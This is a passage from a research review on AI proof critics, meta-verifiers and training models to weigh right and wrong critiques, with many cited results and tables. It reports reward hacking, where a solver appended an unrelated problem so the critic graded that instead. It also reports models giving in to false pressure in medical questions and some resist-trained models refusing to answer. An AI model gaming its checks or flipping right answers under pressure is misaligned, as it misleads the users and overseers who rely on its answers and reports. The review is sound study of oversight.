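| 0 | Gives 0, invents its only fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 1, names no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Gives 0, invents a fatal fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Gives 0.5, invents a minor fault | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rating matters most on flawed proofs. On valid proofs, the score term already penalises false alarms, and the rating only removes the partial reward that a mild false alarm would otherwise earn. In the fourth row, the critic misses the error and still gets a perfect rating. The meta-verifier has instructions to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong, so only the mathematicians' score reveals a missed error.

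After this training, the average rating of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the critic had just been trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the increase may come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate, so new ratings by mathematicians would be a fairer test. If the gain is real, it mainly helps models that read or imitate the critiques, not those rewarded only with the critic's score.

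When the terms are multiplied, a critique with the right score but an invented fault earns zero, the same as a critique with the wrong score, so the reward doesn't show which part was right. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a study of critics that work with images as well as text, reports more accurate verdicts when the verdict and the meta-verification have separate training objectives.

Shao and colleagues also used the ratings to train the model that writes proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, this model tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and nothing if it claims the proof is correct.

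### Labelling new proofs automatically

So far, the method depends on mathematicians' scores. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and scoring them took longer, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

- The critic writes n separate analyses of a proof.
- The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis survives if most of the checks confirm its findings.
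- If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives in any analysis, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give an error rate.

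The choice of n and k matters a lot. Suppose 2% of the analyses of a valid proof contain a false fault that survives checking, and that these errors are independent. Suppose also that a flawed proof has a subtle error that 5% of analyses identify and the checks confirm. The table shows how often the procedure rejects each proof.

| | 8 analyses, 2 must survive | 64 analyses, 2 must survive | 64 analyses, 5 must survive |
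|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Proof with a subtle error | 6% | 84% | 22% |

With eight analyses, the procedure rarely marks a valid proof wrong but nearly always misses the subtle error. With 64, it usually finds the error but also marks more than a third of valid proofs wrong. Another 36% of valid proofs have exactly one surviving false fault and are discarded or sent to a mathematician, so only 27% get the correct score. If five surviving faults are required to mark a proof wrong, few valid proofs are marked wrong, but most subtle errors are missed. To do better on both, the meta-verifier has to reject more false faults without rejecting real ones.

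### When the errors are shared

These figures assume that errors in different analyses are independent. If the critic always objects to a skipped routine step and the meta-verifier always agrees, raising k does not protect valid proofs that skip such steps.

Repeated checks of a single fault have the same weakness. If a meta-verifier wrongly confirms a false fault 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five checks wrongly confirms it only about 6% of the time. If all five checks always make the same errors, the rate stays at 20%. DeepSeekMath-V2 is particularly vulnerable to this because Shao and colleagues trained the critic to do meta-verification too, and a model is likely to accept objections it would have made itself.

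Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The formula for the number of effective votes is

N / [1 + (N − 1)φ],

where N is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

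Nine different models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. These results may not carry over to judging proofs. The answer counted as correct was also the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But repeated samples from one model probably share even more errors than nine different models do.

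Proofs show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs, all with critical errors, and it accepted seven as correct. If its errors had been independent, taking the majority of five judgments would have reduced that to about one, but the researchers found that neither voting nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem.

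### Voting or a second look?

Even so, repeated checking can improve training data. Rahman and colleagues got a better critic by training on a vote over 16 critiques than by training on single critiques. They also tried a form of meta-verification that uses less compute, in which the model writes a critique, checks it for mistakes, and combines the critique and the check into a final version. The table gives the trained critics' F1 scores for finding the first wrong step in a solution.

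| How the training critiques were made | Critic gives verdicts only | Critic also explains |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One critique, then self-review | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the overall verdict, then self-review | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Self-review achieved about half the gain of step-by-step voting, or a little less, with three model calls instead of 16. But using it after a vote lowered the score of the critic that explains, possibly because the review sometimes changes a critique that was already right.

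Rahman and colleagues then used the best explaining critic to supply rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% when the rewards came from an answer key. This may be partly because a critic can penalise lucky answers that match the key.

Agreement worked much less well as a direct reward. When the researchers rewarded whichever answer was most common among 16 attempts, accuracy at first matched that of training with the answer key, but it collapsed after 150 training steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A vote over a fixed set of critiques avoids this problem because the model being trained can't influence the result.

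The trained critic also made errors that the solver could exploit. In early runs, the solver learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the critic judged that problem instead of the assigned one. Rewards reached their maximum while accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to responses that contained more than one answer or any text after the answer.

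### Accepting only after five passes

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used repeated checks to decide when a proof was finished. A model writes and improves a proof, then a critic lists critical errors and gaps in justification. An optional review deletes false items from the list. The model then revises the proof, and if it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the critic five times.

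The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). The models on their own earned between 21% and 38% of the marks, even after choosing the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang observed that the critic seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to steps that mathematicians wouldn't consider gaps, but they didn't measure its error rates.

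Requiring a proof to pass five checks reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. On hard proofs, GPT-5.5 rejects 21.1% of valid proofs (a) and passes 26.7% of flawed ones (b). If a critic made independent errors at these rates, only 0.14% of flawed proofs would pass all five checks, but only 31% of valid proofs would pass too. This is acceptable for someone who needs one good proof, because the system can revise a rejected proof or start again. In a training set, the same rule would mislabel most valid proofs.

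The strict instructions don't suit every model. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Huang and Yang's critic prompt to Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, and took the majority of five judgments on hard problems with known answers. It passed only 15.5% of the solutions with correct answers, and the reported precision implies that it also passed about 8% of those with wrong answers. With a general-purpose prompt, it passed 75% of the solutions with correct answers and 54% of those with wrong answers. Some of the rejections were presumably right, because a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

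### Critiques that carry their own evidence

A critique is easier to check when the critic supplies evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires each critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. A judge can check the witness by reading only a short part of the solution. The false alarm about Chandra's 16 pairings would fail this requirement, because the critic could not quote a line that assumes matching colours.

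Marro and colleagues used the method to rank eight models on mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and answered one another's, producing 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could accept or criticise each answer. After a short debate, the models not involved voted on the critique. Unanimous votes stood, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the rest. The human work took about 90 hours.

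When the researchers replaced the human judges with a model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed (its correlation with the human-judged ranking was at least 0.98). This suggests that a weak judge can check a specific claim about work it could not have produced. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the eight models differed so much in ability that a judge could make quite a few wrong decisions without changing their ranking.

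An answer that survives every critique can still be wrong. Of 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, 160 (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Between the strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory, but comparing answers can't detect a mistake that both models make.

Some valid objections are also hard to support with evidence. If a proof skips a necessary step, there may be no counterexample, because the missing claim may be true. Accepting only counterexamples and contradictions would remove most of the overly strict objections that GPT-5.5 raised against valid proofs, but it would also remove justified complaints about real gaps. Marro and colleagues let critics who identify the gap object that an answer is too obscure to check, but the judge must then decide how much detail a proof needs.

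### Using experts sparingly

For research problems, an expert may have to make the final decision. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to send experts as few wrong solutions as possible without losing the rare correct ones. They cap the false-alarm rate a and then minimize the missed-error rate b.

The OSVerify method separates finding faults from checking them. One model looks for faults in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text in view. A checker then classifies each proposed fault 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one fault receives, and the system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold. The "minor" category lets the checker record a small gap without counting it against the solution.

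The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the false-alarm rate was capped at 5%. The problems come from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Hard2Verify, which is a collection of hard competition problems, and the FirstProof research contest.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 judgments of the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
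| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41.4% of wrong solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and the version with the trained checker 94.8%. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve voting. Rejecting a solution after a single unfavourable vote out of 16, which resembles Huang and Yang's rule, exceeded even a 10% cap on false alarms on the Putnam and FirstProof problems.

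The number of solutions an expert must review for each correct one is

1 + (1 − A)b / [A(1 − a)],

where A is the share of solutions that are correct. If 5% are correct and a is 5%, the Putnam results imply about 13 reviews with voting, seven with OSVerify and three with the trained checker.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. When they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, OSVerify still rejected 77.6% of the wrong solutions, but it also rejected two of the 50 valid ones. The FirstProof set has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% cap allows just one false alarm.

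The trained checker also depended on known answers, but only during training. For wrong solutions, a version of the checker that could see a reference answer judged each proposed fault five times, and the researchers kept the fault as a "substantial" example only if at least three judgments agreed. Without this screening, every fault proposed for a wrong solution counted as real, and the share of wrong Putnam solutions rejected fell from 89.6% to 84.8%. This drop is direct evidence that misleading explanations harm a model learning to check faults. The checker's skill carried over to the FirstProof problems, which were not in its training data.

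Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after revision. A critic that took these mistakes to mean the results were false would have been wrong, even though the proofs were flawed as written.

### Is checking a fault easier than finding one?

All these methods rely on a named fault being easier to check than to find. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on the FirstProof solutions. The model gave a faulty item a higher fault score than a sound one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for individual faults, compared with 50% for guessing.

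The two figures aren't fully comparable because people decided which solutions were valid, while GPT-6 Astra judged which faults were substantial. Both models come from OpenAI and may apply a similar standard of rigour, which would inflate the second figure. The comparison also leaves out faults that nobody proposed. The higher rejection rates in the table are better evidence, because they count missed faults and rely on human labels.

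Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption on people. One group answered exam questions, a second read two answers and gave their own verdict, and a third also read two critiques of those answers. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% in the first group, 82.5% in the second and 90.6% in the third, while the time per question stayed about the same.

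However, people at the later stages could draw on more work by others. When Wen and colleagues compared them with majority votes that took the same total effort, the advantage over the best vote shrank to four percentage points in mathematics, or fewer than three of the 64 questions. On the other four exams it was between zero and 1.6 points. People still got faster on some exams, taking 10 minutes instead of 18 on Chinese reading comprehension, so checking may have been easier even where it was hardly more accurate.

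Models gained less consistently. Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3% when answering mathematics questions, 61.7% when criticising answers, and 64.1% when criticising critiques. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved on both mathematics and English. These models date from 2024, and the OSVerify results suggest that newer models are much better at checking specific faults.

A critique is easiest to check when it makes a specific claim, such as that a calculation is wrong or a line is misquoted. Checking a critique that contains a long argument can be as hard as solving the problem. For example, if a critique traces a program incorrectly, the checker has to trace the program correctly to reject it. Whether a proof leaves out too much depends on a standard of rigour, and the checker may share the critic's standard.

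If the checker tends to miss the same things as the critic, it will accept faults the critic wrongly reports, and errors the critic misses will never be checked. For example, a meta-verifier that examines only the faults named in a critique would not have detected that two of ProofCouncil's answers solved easier problems than the ones posed.

Sending only disputed cases to people can't reveal errors that all the models share. Shao and colleagues' procedure refers a proof to a mathematician when some reported faults survive checking but too few to reject the proof, and Marro and colleagues' method refers a critique when the models disagree. In both, no person reviews a mistake that every model makes. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. To detect shared errors, experts would also have to review a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

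## Can a model learn to reject wrong critiques and still accept right ones?

Models can learn to resist wrong critiques, but many become harder to correct as a result. Training works best when it includes both right and wrong critiques and uses tasks where the model knows enough to tell the two apart.

Filters can keep many wrong critiques out of training data, but a trained model will still encounter them in use. It should change its answer in response to some critiques but not others. A model rewarded only for changing its answer learns to give in to wrong critiques, as the chemistry model often did, while one rewarded only for keeping its answer learns to ignore critiques.

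### Training in one direction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared both kinds of one-sided training with a balanced method, which they call persuasion-balanced training. Their training data came from two small models discussing trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers prompted a model in several ways, for instance to argue from logic or emotion, or to be accepting or resistant. The alternative replies form a tree up to four turns deep. Each reply y gets the score

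s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′),

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that come directly after it. A reply therefore scores well if it is right or if it leads to right answers later.

The researchers then paired replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. In some pairs that reply defended a right answer, and in others it gave up a wrong one. The balanced version used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, while the one-sided versions each used only one kind.

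The researchers tested each model in conversations where the other speaker contradicted its earlier answer. That answer was right in half of the conversations and wrong in the other half. The table shows how often the model ended up with the right answer.

| Training | 8B model, right at first | 8B model, wrong at first | 70B model, right at first | 70B model, wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
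| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the models only to resist made them reject most valid corrections. It didn't help the larger model keep its right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training made both Llama models better at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. In a third model, Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 65.6% to 59.2%.

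Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decides whether to switch answers. They could predict its decision in 96% of cases from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the rival answer. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to choose whichever answer it assigned the higher probability. This rule is reasonable, but it fails when the model assigns the higher probability to the wrong answer. It also works only if the critique proposes another answer, and many critiques just point to a fault.

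Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. After Llama-3.1-8B answered, they sent it three messages in a row, arguing for the right answer if it had been wrong and for a wrong answer if it had been right. The table gives the share of answers it changed to the one the messages argued for.

| Training | Knowledge, right correction | Knowledge, wrong correction | Safety, right correction | Safety, wrong correction |
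|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers, probably because it had little basis for judging corrections on subjects it didn't know. By itself, the balanced model could answer 89% of the safety questions correctly, but only 38% of the knowledge questions.

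### Rewarding the change from first answer to second

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that distinguishes good changes from bad ones. For each science question, the model writes several first answers, receives a message about each one, and answers again. A judge marks the first and second answers, and the reward depends on both marks.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
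|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (repair) | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong (harmful flip) | −1.0 |

The researchers choose at random whether each message opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, so the tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. A model will lose reward on its right answers if it gives in to every objection, and will leave its wrong answers uncorrected if it trusts all praise.

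*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) used these four cases before *ReCrit*, in a similar reward for models that check and revise their own answers. That reward penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one most heavily. It also penalises needless revisions that leave a right answer right, whereas *ReCrit* rewards any right answer that stays right.

ReCrit's rewards make a model somewhat more cautious than a reward for the final answer alone. If the first answer was right, ending with a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 1.6. If the first answer was wrong, it is worth 1.1. With p as the chance that the first answer is wrong, and r and d again as the chances of a repair and a harmful flip, revising increases the expected reward if

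1.1 · p · r > 1.6 · (1 − p) · d.

When r and d are equal, p has to exceed 59%, instead of 50% with a reward for the final answer alone.

A larger difference arises because ReCrit, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts all end with a wrong answer, but two of them started with a right one. A reward for the final answer gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. ReCrit gives −1.0 to the two that switched from right to wrong and −0.1 to the other two, so training makes such switches less likely.

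The same comparison can discourage a model from keeping right answers. If two of four attempts repair a wrong answer and the other two keep a right one, the repairs get a reward of 1.0 each and the others get 0.6. The attempts that kept a right answer are then below average, so training discourages them. A model could also get more reward by answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. Xu and colleagues limit this incentive by training mainly on the second response. Average accuracy on first answers fell by 1.3 points in their smaller model and rose by 1.3 points in the larger one, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to answer wrongly first.

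### Where ReCrit's gains came from

On three sets of questions about chemistry, biology and earth science, ReCrit raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model (Qwen3.5-4B) and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers added them to the larger model one at a time. Repairs and harmful flips are percentages of all questions, and the net gain is accuracy after feedback minus accuracy before it.

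| Version of the 9B model | Repairs | Harmful flips | Net gain | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | +0.11 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | +0.17 | 45.03 |
| Reward for the four transitions | 7.54 | 3.33 | +4.21 | 50.12 |
| With calibrated weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | +5.10 | 51.24 |
| With more weight on the second response | 8.11 | 1.68 | +6.43 | 53.00 |
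| With a finalisation model | 13.54 | 4.58 | +8.97 | 55.59 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answer more often, but the extra corrections and the extra changes from right to wrong nearly cancelled out. This reward should in principle be enough, since a model earns the most by always ending with the right answer, but attempts at the same question often received the same reward, which left little to learn from. Xu and colleagues found that rewards for attempts at the same question varied much more under ReCrit.

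Up to the second-to-last row, ReCrit worked as intended. Repairs almost tripled while harmful flips fell from 2.68% to 1.68%. The last step then raised harmful flips to 4.58%, so the overall improvement came from more repairs. From the first row to the last, harmful flips rose from about 6% to 10% of the first answers that were right.

The finalisation model responsible for this is a separate model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. The researchers present it mainly as a way to put answers into a consistent format, but formatting alone is unlikely to add 5.4 points of repairs and 2.9 points of harmful flips, so it probably solves some of the questions again. Developers who care most about accuracy would include it, but it might not suit those who want a model to keep its right answers. Even without it, ReCrit scores 53.0%, compared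 with 48.9% for the strongest competing method, a version of GRPO that uses written critiques.

The smaller model shows the same pattern more strongly. After training, its harmful flips rose from 1.4% to 5.5% of the roughly 620 test questions (from 9 to 33), and its repairs rose from 0.3% to 19.1% (from 2 to 121). The researchers didn't test the smaller model without the finalisation step, so the step's share of these flips is unknown.

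A small penalty for staying wrong also increased repairs. In a separate test, the model repaired 3.5% of answers with no penalty and 5.1% with the standard penalty of 0.1. Raising the penalty to 0.4 sharply reduced repairs and led the model to change more correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers think the higher penalty made it overreact to criticism.

The messages in ReCrit only pressure the model or make requests of it, and none contains a false technical argument. One question asks how many carbon signals an NMR spectrometer would detect in cubane-1,3-dicarboxylic acid, a cube of eight carbon atoms with two acid groups attached. The model first answered 3, which is correct for a better-known compound with the acid groups at opposite corners of the cube. Here the acid groups are at diagonal corners of one face, so the eight cage carbons form four equivalent pairs, each giving one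 signal, and the two acid carbons give a fifth. When asked to verify its answer, the model found the mistake and answered 5.

This kind of training can teach a model to reconsider its work regardless of a message's tone. That doesn't mean the model would recognise a misleading explanation. In the MulFeRL experiments, false diagnoses did more harm than no feedback.

### Learning to distrust false tests

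Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models false evidence in *COBALT*. A model writes a program, sees a test that the program fails, and revises the program. The researchers corrupted this feedback by taking two tests with different expected outputs and swapping the outputs. In one example, the program was supposed to recognise prime numbers, but a corrupted test listed 0 as prime. The model added a line that returned "True" for 0, which satisfied the test but contradicted the problem.

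A corrupted test, like a misleading explanation, contains a specific false claim. It is easier to check than many critiques because the model can work out the right output from the problem statement. Even so, all six models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised their programs in response to tests that included corrupted ones.

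Ordinary reinforcement learning, with correct tests, made Qwen3 8B worse at rejecting false ones. After training, it made 855 harmful changes to fit false tests, up from 229 before. Paul and colleagues' equation-writing model also learned to rely too much on its critic when it trained with a critic that was always right.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by running programs from the existing training data on corrupted tests and adding about 6,900 of the resulting examples to 13,100 normal ones. The reward was based on correct hidden tests, so a model that followed a false test usually received a lower reward. Harmful changes fell to 85. When the feedback included some corrupted tests, the model trained with the added examples gained 2.8 points of accuracy over eight rounds of revision, reaching 50.5%, while accuracy without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

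The researchers also measured how often the model's next program passed the test in the feedback. The "cleaner subset" contains the problems where at least a quarter of the attempts produced a correct program at some point.

| Training data | Follows right feedback | Follows corrupted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, normal examples only | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| All problems, corrupted examples added | 51.5% | 2.1% |
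| Cleaner subset, normal examples only | 74.8% | 13.5% |
| Cleaner subset, corrupted examples added | 74.4% | 1.6% |

Across all problems, the model followed right feedback about 14 percentage points less often after the extra training, and wrong feedback about 13 points less often. If following right feedback does as much good as following wrong feedback does harm, the extra training is worthwhile only when more than half of the feedback is wrong. On the cleaner subset, it would be worthwhile even if only 3% of the feedback were wrong.

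A model can accept correct feedback and still fail to follow it. The researchers read 50 cases in which the model had failed to follow a correct test. In most, it had tried to use the test but made the wrong change. In nine, it had questioned the feedback, with remarks such as "Maybe the feedback is wrong".

The results on the cleaner subset suggest that the model can learn to reject wrong critiques and accept right ones on problems it can solve. They may somewhat overstate this ability, because a correct program always passes the correct tests, so choosing problems by whether the model solved them partly selects cases in which it followed right feedback. The added examples slightly lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to greater caution about feedback on hard or unfamiliar problems.

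### Firmness and openness in medical questions

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly compares methods on both resistance to wrong critiques and openness to right ones. A model first answers a multiple-choice medical question. A simulated user then challenges the answer three times in one of four ways: repeatedly expressing doubt, claiming the authority of a senior doctor, giving a plausible but false physiological argument, or warning that another answer would be safer for the patient. The researchers count how many correct first answers the model keeps.

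Models that first answered correctly did not always keep their answers. GPT-4o got 97.9% of the questions right at first but kept only 41.5% of those answers, and it kept about 4% under pressure from a supposed senior doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92.2% of its right answers overall. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between training methods will stay relevant longer than these scores.

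The researchers' method, R-FT, trains a model on conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 uses medical reasoning to defend a correct diagnosis against challenges. It raised the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B kept from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training only on DeepSeek-R1's first answers, without the challenges, raised it to just 6.4%. So examples of good medical reasoning were not enough, and the model also needed examples of resisting pressure.

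Xiao and colleagues ran a second test on the same 800 questions to check whether the trained models could still be corrected. They gave the model valid clinical evidence against its first answer if that answer was wrong, and pressured it without new evidence if the answer was right. The overall score is the share of questions on which the model responded correctly. They compared R-FT with persuasion-balanced training and with Tan and colleagues' method. The middle column of the table comes from the main test.

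| Method | Valid corrections accepted | Right answers kept under pressure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' method | 98.0% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 78.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| R-FT | 59.7% | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The method most open to correction had the lowest overall score. The method with the highest score rejected two in five valid corrections, which could be a serious fault in a medical assistant, since a doctor who presents real evidence of a mistake would often fail to change the assistant's answer.

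The overall ranking also depends on how often the model is right at first. The trained models initially answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, so their scores depend mostly on whether they kept those answers. If they had been right only a quarter of the time but otherwise behaved the same way, accepting corrections would have mattered more and the ranking would be reversed, with overall scores of about 76% for Tan and colleagues' method, 74% for persuasion-balanced training and 70% for R-FT.

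R-FT had an advantage on the pressure test because its training used the same four kinds of challenge, although on different questions. Rewriting or translating the challenges made almost no difference, so it had not simply memorised their wording. The researchers don't report how readily the untrained Llama model accepted valid evidence, so we can't tell how much R-FT training reduced the model's willingness to accept it.

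The second test is also easier than real use because its evidence always supports the right answer and its pressure comes without evidence. A model could do well by changing its answer only when it sees new clinical facts, but this rule would not protect it from a critique that invents such facts.

These three methods don't prove that a model must become less open to right critiques as it becomes firmer against wrong ones. Persuasion-balanced training improved both firmness and openness in two models on trivia questions, and COBALT's corrupted examples made the model much less likely to follow false tests, with almost no loss in performance on problems it could solve. A model can improve in both firmness and openness only if it can tell right critiques from wrong ones. Otherwise, it can only accept more of both kinds or fewer of both.

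### Training on misleading guidance alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether a model could learn to be selective from bad guidance alone. The guidance was a plan, written by another model, that listed the steps for solving a task. Unlike a critique, a plan comes before the solution, but the model still has to decide whether to follow advice that may be wrong. Misleading plans lowered the scores of three recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2, on all four kinds of task in the main test. Gemini's score in mathematics fell from 76.7% to 33.3%.

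The researchers first trained smaller models to imitate successful solutions to problems that came with a misleading plan. They then used reinforcement learning, again with only misleading plans, and rewarded the models for completing the task. A model that rejects bad plans and one that ignores all plans behave identically on this training data, so neither stage can favor one over the other. The models therefore had to retain any ability to use good plans without practicing it.

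| Stage | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2026, after imitation | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2026, after reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| WebShop, before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| WebShop, after imitation | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| WebShop, after reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

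On the AIME competition problems, imitation made the model much less vulnerable to bad plans, but good plans stopped helping. Reinforcement learning brought the score with good plans back to 80.0% but lost half of the improvement with bad ones. A bad plan then lowered the score by 16.7 points compared with having no plan, almost as much as the original 20. The set has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems, and much of this pattern could be chance.

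The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, were steadier. Bad plans almost stopped doing harm, and the score with good plans barely changed. But the advantage of a good plan over no plan shrank from 10.4 points to 2.8, mainly because the model had become better at shopping without a plan.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of advice. When four copies of the original AIME model discussed problems, their influence on one another led to two repairs and two harmful flips in 150 rounds. After imitation there were eleven repairs and one harmful flip, and after reinforcement learning there were five repairs and three harmful flips. This test is the closest to critique and revision, and the gain after imitation is encouraging, but the numbers are very small.

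In another test, the researchers gave the model notes about past information, along with tools for checking the original records. With false notes, its score rose from 10.0% before training to 13.3% after both stages. Without notes, it rose from 21.1% to 25.6%. False notes therefore lowered its score by 11.1 points before training and 12.3 points afterwards. The model got better at the task but no less vulnerable to false notes, although the researchers describe its higher score with false notes as greater robustness.
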